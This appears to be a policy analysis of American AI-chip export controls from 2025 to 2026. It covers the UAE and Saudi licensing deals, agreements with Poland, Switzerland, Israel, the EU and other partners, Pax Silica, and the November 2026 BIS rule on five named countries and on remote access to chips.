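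The campus had no working AI chips in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, so it relied on construction schedules for what had happened since. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced in December that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test their power, cooling and other systems before normal operation.

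The original target was the end of 2026, so any delay was small. In December 2025, Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that the builders had moved the target up to the third quarter, but they missed that date. The embassy's claim that the first 500 megawatts would come online in 2026 looks wrong, or at least refers to more than these two buildings.

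War has made the rest of the campus less certain. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. In April, its armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a revised plan to spread the computing over smaller sites, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether the Emirates had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

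Other Emirati buyers have obtained chips. In August 2026, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported an expansion by Aleria. The company was not on the July list, so it would have needed a licence for advanced chips unless BIS had since added it.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, just as Trump arrived. During the visit, the kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, containing several hundred thousand chips. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips.

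Humain did not get its licence until the crown prince visited Washington in November. According to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, the two governments signed an AI memorandum on 18 November, and their foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership the next day. Humain received approval for 35,000 GB300s on 19 November, almost twice the number it needed for the first phase.

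At the same time, Humain and Nvidia expanded their plans to up to 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The new total is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Saudi Arabia will get.

A year later, Humain was still mostly announcing plans, loans and building work. In September 2026, it and a partner began building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, it announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing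 plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts. It is unclear how many of the 35,000 chips licensed in 2025 have reached Saudi Arabia.

Money and electricity may now limit Humain more than licences do. On 8 November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. About $293 million was for chips using 25 megawatts, and the rest was for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the October ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts would run about 8,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed a year earlier.

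### Which terms outsiders can check

Both governments have published summaries of the Emirati agreement, but they omit most of the details an outsider would need to judge it.

| Term | What is public | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain in 2025; the Emirati allowance of 500,000 a year is known only from unnamed sources | The size of buildings and power supplies, but not deliveries |
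| Investment in the United States | Pledges of $1.4 trillion and $600 billion, and an Emirati commitment to match | Individual projects, but not whether they are additional |
| Security | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain | Almost nothing |
| American operators | Eight approved companies in the Emirates; OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Who operates a site, but not all of its customers |
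| Distance from China | G42's earlier promises to sell Chinese holdings and remove Huawei equipment | Some share sales, but not equipment or remote customers |

Public accounts differ on what the UAE's matching investment requires. Freifeld's sources said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. Tom's Hardware described a dollar-for-dollar match. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in July, mentioned only "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. BIS also valued existing Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, which makes it hard to tell how much of the pledge is new.

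American officials can check more than the public can. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates, and licence holders must report to BIS. G42 is also testing a system that uses cryptography to record the work its chips do, so that American officials can see who is using them. The system could reveal a Chinese customer renting computing power, which a physical inspection would probably miss. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised the system, called it voluntary.

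Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement in 2024 on cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks, written in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers only those two companies. Saudi Arabia's public commitments are vaguer. The Commerce Department did not say whether Humain had to avoid Chinese suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a Huawei page advertising a cloud region in Saudi Arabia.

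### The deals compared with the diffusion rule

Under the diffusion rule, each country would have had its cap of 49,900 H100s, plus a separate quota for each approved operator. Counting each GB300 as 60,000 TPP, the approval of November 2025 for either company comes to

35,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 133,000 H100-equivalents.

| | H100-equivalents | National caps |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the Emirates, under all licences to September 2025 | 26,000 | 0.5 |
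| G42 or Humain, approval of November 2025 | 133,000 | 2.7 |
| One approved operator under the diffusion rule, end of 2026 | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| One approved operator under the diffusion rule, 2027 | 320,000 | 6.4 |
| G42's reported share, 2025 to 2027, if all GB300s | 1.1 million | 23 |
| Reported Emirati allowance, 2025 to 2027, if all GB300s | 5.7 million | 114 |

Bloomberg and Reuters both reported that G42's share would be three or four times what Biden's rule allowed. That is right only if BIS had made G42 an approved operator. G42's share of 1.1 million was about 3.6 times the 2027 quota for an approved operator and 23 times the ordinary national cap.

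The approvals of 2025 were much smaller than the headlines suggested. They exceeded the quota of 100,000 H100s that Biden's rule set for an approved operator for the end of 2025, but came to only half of the quota for the end of 2026. If G42 had won approval under that rule, it could have had more chips by the end of 2026 than its first Trump licence allowed. The July 2026 list removed G42's limit, at least until April 2027.

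American companies would have gained most from the reported allowance, with a share of 1.2 million chips over three years, or about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. They would have needed about 65 million H100-equivalents worldwide to place that many in the Emirates under the 7% limit on any one second-tier country. That worldwide total is about 64 times the computing power that Oracle planned for OpenAI in Abilene.

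Stargate UAE shows when the two policies diverge in practice. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit performance. BIS counts a chip's highest score, so if the chips are GB300s, the total by that method would be about 380,000. That exceeds an approved operator's quota even for 2027, whereas the lower count would fit within the 2026 quota. The full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects in early 2028, would have about 2 million H100-equivalents even on the lower count, far more than the diffusion rule would have allowed one Emirati operator to own.

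### Moving strategic computing abroad

Critics objected first to the location of the data centres. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that overly generous Gulf deals would offshore a strategic industry to countries with large subsidies and lower wages, but different interests and values. An American company operating a data centre in Abu Dhabi can decide who uses it but can't move it if the US and UAE governments fall out.

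The administration replied that the deals would spread American technology abroad and bring investment to the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, emphasised that American companies would run the data centres. David Sacks, who led much of the negotiation, argued that China was catching up and that the country that built its network of partners fastest would win.

His argument about speed was weaker for 2025 than he suggested. On the BIS estimate, Huawei's entire output that year was only slightly more than G42's first licence covered, so China could not have supplied the Abu Dhabi campus. The argument about capital and energy is stronger, because American developers were short of electricity and the Gulf had plenty of both electricity and capital. But Washington gains little if the investment merely replaces projects the Emirates would have funded anyway.

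The Iranian attacks showed that data centres in the Gulf were vulnerable to military strikes, a risk that neither side had emphasised in 2025. Amazon's services from the damaged sites were still disrupted in September 2026. Moving the computing underground or spreading it across more sites may protect it, but will probably reduce the cost advantage that made the Gulf attractive.

### Diversion and remote access

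Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, demanded "verifiable guardrails" when the Emirati deal leaked. Others in Washington worried that China could obtain chips from the Emirates or use them remotely. Hawkins and colleagues reported that it was unclear whether the administration would stop Chinese companies from training models there.

The administration pointed to security guarantees and checks on customers. These could plausibly protect against smuggling, since it would be hard to remove thousands of chips unnoticed from a campus that American companies run. It is harder to assess how well they guard against remote access, because the conditions are secret. The diffusion rule had published its 19 sets of conditions for approved operators, so critics could debate whether they were strict enough.

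### Conflicts of interest

Besides Sacks's own investments, critics have pointed to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owns. Two weeks before the campus announcement, the company said that MGX, an Emirati investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, would use World Liberty's digital currency to make a $2 billion investment. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty.

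The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and The New York Times found no evidence of an explicit exchange of chips for the cryptocurrency business. The administration also had policy reasons for the deal that were independent of private gain. But a conflict of interest doesn't require a proven exchange. Sheikh Tahnoon was negotiating for chips while his firms did business with the president's family, and most of the chip deal's terms are secret. In the July 2026 rule, BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, but gave no specific reason for singling it out.

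### Was bargaining slow?

The Carnegie Endowment had predicted that case-by-case bargaining would bog the government down. The Gulf deals were slow even though the president had announced them himself, the buyers had plenty of money, and Washington was negotiating with only two governments. G42 and Humain waited just over six months for their first approvals, and the UAE waited a year for the first chips that its ambassador publicly confirmed.

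It is unclear whether the wait delayed any computing. When G42 received its licence in November 2025, the first two buildings at Stargate UAE were only partly built, so G42 could not have installed the chips there. Some of the delay also gave Washington the leverage it wanted, because the Emirates had to produce investment plans before the United States issued the October licences.

The July 2026 list is the best evidence that Carnegie had identified a real problem. After 14 months, the administration replaced individual licences for the main Emirati buyers with standing approval and set a 30-day deadline for new requests. BIS expected the upgrade, which also covers military and energy equipment, to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year. According to Carnegie, a worldwide licence requirement would have produced thousands. Few of those applicants could have offered the president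 investment on the scale of a trillion dollars.

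## Agreements with allies and other partners

Poland, Switzerland and Israel regained full access to AI chips without signing an agreement. In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the diffusion rule, so their companies could still import chips without a licence.

Over the next 18 months, the United States still reached a series of agreements on AI with its partners. Most grew out of talks about tariffs or supply chains, and many do not mention AI chips. Outside the Gulf, none of the main agreements promised a partner a specific number of chips.

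### Poland

Poland does not appear to have signed any agreement with Washington on AI chips or technology security. As an EU member, it is covered by the August 2025 EU-US trade statement and by the EU's signature of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Poland had not joined Pax Silica in its own name as of June 2026, according to the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

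Poland's plans now exceed the old cap. In July 2026 the government entered the competition to host an EU-backed AI gigafactory. It promised to buy €100 million of AI services from the site between 2028 and 2033, with a matching sum from the EU, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland enters race to host EU-backed AI gigafactory* (2026). The government expects contracts in early 2027 and a working site in 2028.

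A gigafactory would have needed at least twice as many chips as the caps allowed Poland, so the bidders would have had to find an approved operator. Without the caps, they can order chips on the same terms as a German rival.

Having no agreement could still hurt Poland. Under the draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026, a Polish gigafactory would have had to wait for diplomats to negotiate government-to-government assurances.

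In December 2026, Poland and six other countries launched EFAI, a project meant to speed up AI development and make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese technology, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The project resembles the "Third Way" that CSIS predicted, but it began a year and a half after BIS dropped the caps, so the diffusion rule is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

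### Switzerland

In November 2025 Switzerland, which had hired lobbyists to win full access to AI chips, agreed to a framework for a trade deal with the United States, alongside Liechtenstein. The *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States–Switzerland–Liechtenstein Agreement* (2025) dealt mainly with tariffs, which Trump had raised to 39% on Swiss goods in August. The United States said it would charge 15% on most Swiss goods, or its normal tariff where that was higher. Switzerland said it would encourage its companies to invest at least $200 billion in the United States over five years, a third of it by the end of 2026.

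The statement does not mention AI chips, and it mentions semiconductors only to limit American tariffs on Swiss ones. The passage closest to the diffusion rule is a sentence in which the three governments say they intend to strengthen cooperation "with regard to U.S. export controls and sanctions". The White House listed this cooperation among the benefits of the deal in a fact sheet reproduced by the American Presidency Project.

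Under the diffusion rule, such cooperation could have earned Switzerland a higher cap. By November 2025 Switzerland no longer had a cap, and it offered the cooperation as part of a bargain over tariffs. The United States said it would consider Swiss investment when applying the tariffs, but did not link chip exports to any part of the bargain.

The statement is not legally binding. The governments hoped to conclude a full agreement by the end of March 2026 but missed that date. In June, the Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026) set out further concessions on product testing, cars, medical devices and public procurement, but again none on chips. Talks on a binding agreement were continuing, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *US tariffs* (2026), and the Swiss government said it expected Washington to meet its commitments.

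In December 2025, the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce reminded its members that Swiss companies were also still waiting for the promised replacement for the diffusion rule (Swiss AmCham, 2025). Although Swiss buyers had the access they wanted, they had no assurance that it would last.

### Israel

Israel moved closest to Washington. It was a founding member of Pax Silica in December 2025, and a month later it launched its own partnership with the United States on AI, research and critical technologies. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) covers joint research on subjects from robotics to energy, with a "renewed focus on protection of sensitive technologies". An existing committee on economic cooperation between the two countries would supervise the work.

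The two governments' only promise on chips was to expand existing research projects. They created no legal obligations, committed no money and set no terms for buying Nvidia's products. Israeli companies did not need such terms because they could buy the chips without a licence.

They have ambitious plans for buying chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its latest chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). If all of them were B200s, the weakest likely case, they would come to

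200,000 × 36,000 = 7.2 billion TPP,

or about nine national allocations under the diffusion rule. The comparison is a little unfair to the rule, since its caps ran only to 2027 and approved operators could have installed some of these chips outside them. Still, Israel could hardly have planned on this scale while it had a fixed cap and no promise of approvals.

### The EU's promise to buy $40 billion of chips

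In January 2025 the European Commission was asking Washington to let all 27 member states buy American chips without limits. By August, Washington had obtained a promise that they would buy them. In a joint statement on trade, the EU said that it intended to purchase at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. At early 2025 prices of about $25,000 per H100, that would pay for

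$40 billion ÷ $25,000 = 1.6 million H100s,

nearly twice the combined three-year allocation of the 17 capped members.

The promise is weaker than it sounds because the statement sets no deadline for buying the chips, although it sets one for energy purchases, and the Commission cannot order companies to buy from Nvidia. The €20 billion the Commission had announced for gigafactories is little more than half the promised sum, so private cloud companies would have to do much of the buying, and they might well have bought as many chips without the statement.

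The EU also said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavour to facilitate" chip exports once these were in place. This is the clearest link between security commitments and chip access in any of the European agreements. It had little practical effect in 2025, because ordinary buyers in the EU did not need a licence. If Washington later imposed a licence requirement, it could cite this passage and ask what the EU had done to tighten its security.

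The statement treats the EU as a single bloc, as the Commission had wanted, and this may be its most useful feature for Poland.

### Memoranda with Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with three countries from the old first tier. Britain's came first, in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers joint work on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Japan and South Korea followed in October with broader memoranda that also deal with exporting AI systems together and protecting sensitive research. None of the three deals is binding or specifies a quantity of chips.

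Such a document offered Britain little protection. The memorandum was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 Washington suspended work on the memorandum, reportedly because of disputes unrelated to AI, over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

The suspension did not stop chip shipments, because British companies could import the chips without a licence. In the week of the state visit, Nvidia and its partners had announced plans for up to 120,000 Nvidia chips in Britain. At the end of October, the company announced more than 260,000 chips for the South Korean government and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. These orders depended on Nvidia's supply and the buyers' money, and would have been legal without any agreement between governments.

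### India and Malaysia

India got a more favourable statement about chips than most partners did. In February 2026, in a framework for an interim trade agreement, the two governments said they would significantly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods, including technology, over five years. But the framework contains no quota or guaranteed supply, and the United States had already dropped the main obstacle, the national cap, in May 2025.

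Malaysia gave the firmest commitment. The trade agreement it signed in October 2025 is written as a binding treaty and will take effect once both countries complete their domestic procedures. It commits Malaysia to align with unilateral US export controls and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them. Malaysia already required companies to give 30 days' notice before sending American AI chips out of the country. The two governments also announced that companies in Malaysia would buy an estimated $150 billion of semiconductors, aerospace parts and data-centre equipment.

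In return Malaysia got a lower tariff but no promise about chips. In November 2026 BIS newly named five countries whose buyers need a licence, including Malaysia. BIS had reason for concern, because much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity was for Chinese customers. But if Washington was rewarding governments for cooperating on export controls, Malaysia's commitment should have counted heavily in its favour.

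### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program with an executive order in July 2025. It is a way of selling American technology rather than an agreement between governments. A group of companies puts together a "full-stack" package, which has to include:

- chips, servers, storage and networking
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or farming

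The group names the countries it wants to sell to and the help it needs from Washington. The Commerce Department chooses the best proposals after consulting other departments. The government can then support them with loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risk, or diplomatic help. The department opened the program in March 2026.

A ministry in Kenya, for example, could get a working system with American financing instead of assembling one from separate suppliers. But American companies would supply every layer, making it harder to change suppliers later. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, stated this aim openly in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, saying the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

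The program does not relax export controls, and the order requires the companies to comply with them. A Saudi buyer in the program still needs a licence to import chips that a Polish buyer outside it can import without one.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the widest of these arrangements and looks most like a new list of trusted countries. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, less vulnerable to pressure from China. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) names seven countries that signed the declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and another document, on the opportunities of AI, had 35.

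In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members say they will work together on investment screening, trusted data networks, and the enforcement of each country's own policies for protecting sensitive technology. The closest they come to promising chip access is a pledge, covering the full range of AI technology, to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners." They do not define a trusted partner, say who decides which partners qualify, or set a procedure for a country that thinks another has not kept its commitments.

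In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected Pax Silica members to gain from access to advanced chips. Norwegian officials hoped for a more modest benefit, saying that joining could improve market access for the country's technology companies, according to Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains*.

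So far, membership has made little visible difference to who needs a licence. Kazakhstan joined in June 2026 but is still in a group of countries for which BIS requires a licence. Switzerland was not on The National's list of members, yet its companies don't need one.

On 15 November 2026, Singapore and eight other partners signed a second document with the United States, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. Four days later, BIS's new licence requirement for Singapore took effect.

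The other signatories in San Francisco were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. The ten governments agreed on what counts as a sensitive technology and proposed five working groups, on topics including supply chains, AI adoption and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without the obligations of a treaty. Any measures would need further decisions by each government.

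The US government has also been slow to fund the initiative. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

A project in Panama could eventually connect Pax Silica to export controls. The State Department offered up to $50 million for a system that would check cargo using customs declarations, shipping records and cryptographic seals, and give trusted shipments faster treatment. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an assessment for the think tank ORF America, Bean points out that such tracking could help officials enforce controls on AI chips. The project's planned second phase includes Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. By November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm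 that the department had chosen anyone to build the system.

### The agreements side by side

| Agreement | Binding? | What the partner gives | Does chip access depend on it? | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU joint statement | No | Intention to buy $40 billion of AI chips; security requirements like Washington's | On paper, in part; ordinary EU buyers need no licence | Issued August 2025 |
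| British memorandum | No | Joint work on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology | No | Washington suspended work in December 2025 |
| Japanese and South Korean memoranda | No | Joint research and AI exports; protection of sensitive research | No | Signed October 2025 |
| Swiss framework | No | $200 billion of investment; cooperation on export controls | No | Talks on a binding agreement continuing in June 2026 |
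| Israeli partnership | No | Joint research; protection of sensitive technology | No | Launched January 2026 |
| Indian trade framework | No | Large purchases of American goods, including technology | No | Issued February 2026 |
| Malaysian trade agreement | Yes, once in force | Alignment with American export controls | No | Signed October 2025; BIS imposed a licence requirement in November 2026 |
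| American AI Exports Program | Not an agreement between governments | Buyers adopt a package of American technology | No; the usual licence rules apply | Opened March 2026 |
| Pax Silica declaration | No | Cooperation on supply chains, investment screening and technology protection | Only a promise to "endeavor" to provide access | 25 signatories by August 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | Shared definitions; participation in five proposed working groups | No | Ten governments signed in November 2026 |

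Chip access depended on a bilateral agreement only in the Gulf, because the United States could withhold export licences there. After May 2025 it had no licences to withhold from Poland or Switzerland, and used tariffs as leverage instead.

Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS had expected as much in early 2025.

### A public list or separate deals

The diffusion rule made every country's rank public on the day it came out. A Polish minister could see that Germany was on the list of top-tier countries and Poland was not, and could protest publicly. Separate deals give a government much less to object to. Israel has its own AI partnership with Washington and helped found Pax Silica, while Poland has no such partnership and was not a founder, but no American document ranks Poland below Israel.

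The newer groupings imply a different ranking from the old tiers. Of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco, only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea had been in the first tier. The other five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had faced caps. No EU country signed, so the group included Qatar but not Germany or France.

According to CEPA's *Pax Silica*, the early members were chosen more for political trust and strategic alignment than for technological strength. Much the same could be said of the 18 countries on the diffusion rule's list. But Germany loses no chips by not being an early member, which is probably the main reason its absence has caused less anger than the tiers did.

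Membership of Pax Silica is also uneven within the EU. Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden had joined individually by June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the EU as a whole, and presented this as good for European business and the EU's technological sovereignty.

France, which had been in the first tier, disagreed. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times* that cites Euronews, reports that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Beijing has an obvious interest in publicising such a quarrel. While Poland had feared exclusion from the American system in 2025, France feared being drawn too far into it.

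Separate deals can also fit each partner better than the same cap for India and Malta, but their terms vary for reasons nobody outside the talks can check. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres and the rest for state-owned QAI. A year earlier, the department's first licences for G42 and Humain had covered 35,000 chips each.

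If Qatar's chips are all GB300s, QAI's share alone would be seven to eight times what the diffusion rule allocated to a single country. Washington may have had good reasons to be more generous with Qatar, such as better security or more money for American projects. But it has not published criteria that would let Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan work out what they would have to offer for the same number of chips.

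Military loyalty can also count in case-by-case bargaining if it comes at the right moment. It did not help Poland in 2025, but it was part of the reason the US promoted the UAE in July 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported the promotion under the headline *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

The diffusion rule was not fully transparent either, since BIS never explained its country rankings. But the rule's limits and conditions were public, so anyone could work out what they meant for a particular data centre.

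A public list is also somewhat harder to change for one country alone. To demote Japan under the diffusion rule, BIS would have had to publish an amendment and defend it. Washington didn't have to amend any regulation when it suspended its memorandum with Britain because of disputes over food and taxes. But a published rule offers limited protection, since BIS stopped enforcing the whole diffusion rule with a press release. Most allies' access to chips also still depends on the licence requirements that BIS sets by regulation for each group of countries, and BIS can change those quickly too, as Singapore and Malaysia found.

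Some analysts doubt that partners will keep cooperating on these terms. Pablo Chavez, who is affiliated with CNAS, told CEPA that Washington's policy "reads as selective accommodation", because the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China for a 25% fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls. Dutch and Japanese officials could fairly ask why their companies have to refuse Chinese customers when an American company does not.

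Bean is more favourable to Pax Silica, which he considers the best available forum of its kind. He likes that it lets Washington tailor its arrangement with each partner to that partner's strengths. But he reports that critics find it unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since Canada and Mexico are missing. He also finds few tangible results as of August 2026, and warns that the effort will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

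Washington has not offered the group guaranteed access to chips, an obvious benefit, perhaps because guaranteeing it to every member would give up the leverage Washington used in the Gulf.

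## The November 2026 rule and its five named countries

On 19 November 2026, 18 months after promising to do so, BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. The repeal came in a regulation whose main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. The same regulation requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which had needed them before 2025. (Following an executive order, BIS refers to AI as "Super Intelligence".)

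Exporters had three days to prepare for the new rule after its text first became public, plus a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster. They had four months to prepare for the diffusion rule. Like the diffusion rule, the new regulation is an interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export controls itself, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The release does not explain why. A former official had blamed disagreement inside the administration for the failure of the March draft, so the White House may have wanted someone outside BIS to settle the disagreement.

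### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and its national caps. The 18 favoured countries lost their special status because there was no longer a general requirement to exempt them from. BIS also dropped the control on model weights, so a Polish company that trains a very large closed model no longer needs an American licence under that control to send the weights abroad.

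The diffusion rule had merged the older controls on China, the Gulf and Central Asia into its worldwide requirement, so deleting that requirement would have left no country-based licence requirement even for China. BIS therefore replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

Two parts of the diffusion rule survived. One is a licence exception for chips that companies hold for manufacturing, which keeps parts moving between factories. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, on which the new controls depend. Without it, Washington would have had a much weaker claim to control an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States.

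BIS wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". That is true of the caps, but since May 2026 BIS had said it was enforcing the part of the rule that contained the older headquarters test for Chinese-owned companies.

### Licences for five countries

BIS said it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, which it called "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, since a higher-than-normal risk can still be acceptable.

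The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter reports the sales. If a Malaysian, a Polish, a German and an American company each wanted 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, all but the American company would need a licence.

Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the diffusion rule, because its small-order exemption no longer exists. A university in Bangkok that wants 50 H100s now has to apply to BIS. Large buyers no longer face a fixed national cap, so they could get more chips than the diffusion rule allowed if BIS approves their applications.

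American cloud companies gain most. They don't need a licence, and the diffusion rule's 7% limit on any one second-tier country has gone.

BIS also tightened a related rule, under which chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. Factories now have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country subject to the licence requirement. A designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get its chips made in Taiwan, even if they are not meant for AI.

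### The diversion cases

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres were reportedly missing chips. In November 2026 the US put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

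The company was still expanding shortly before the blacklisting. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) includes a photograph from 22 October of a large data centre the company was building at Kota Tinggi in Malaysia.

The News International places the blacklisted companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It lists one of them, PT Megaspeed International, as Malaysian, but "PT" is the prefix of an Indonesian company. If the company is Indonesian, this group of companies has links to four of the five named countries.

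Brazil's place on the list is harder to explain. The country has no obvious connection to Megaspeed, and the Supermicro case, the other large allegation, does not account for its inclusion either. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2025 that smugglers might move to India or Latin America when controls tightened elsewhere. BIS may have reasoned similarly, or acted on unpublished intelligence, but it did not name India, which also has a fast-growing data-centre industry.

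The evidence is therefore good for Malaysia and Singapore and thinner for Thailand and Indonesia, and there is none on the public record for Brazil. Even in Malaysia, the requirement covers every non-American buyer, while the known allegations concern only a few companies.

Unlike a worldwide requirement, the list also leaves room for a smuggler to set up a new front company in a country that BIS has not named. The commerce secretary may add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. But officials would first have to notice that chips were going missing, and they would have less information without licence applications from the new country.

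### Chips that Chinese companies rent

BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. It has not fully abandoned that view, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out. Instead, it regulates the chips on their way to the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, another embargoed country or Macau. In H100s, the threshold is

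12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760.

It is only 200 GB300s, fewer than fill three standard racks.

The requirement also applies after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Warsaw rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. That is about 7.9 million TPP, so nobody needs a licence. If the customer later wants 800, the total rises to 12.7 million, and the data centre must apply for a licence even if it had no part in the original export. It can't avoid this by splitting the chips between Warsaw and Kraków and running them as one system, because BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres.

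BIS also excluded the chips from the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The chips therefore remain controlled even when they are built into a foreign-made server.

The threshold is very low if the aim is to stop the training of new frontier models. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models for military and intelligence work, which takes far fewer chips. The diffusion rule had mainly restricted rentals for training the largest models. With one exception, the new control applies to any use of the chips.

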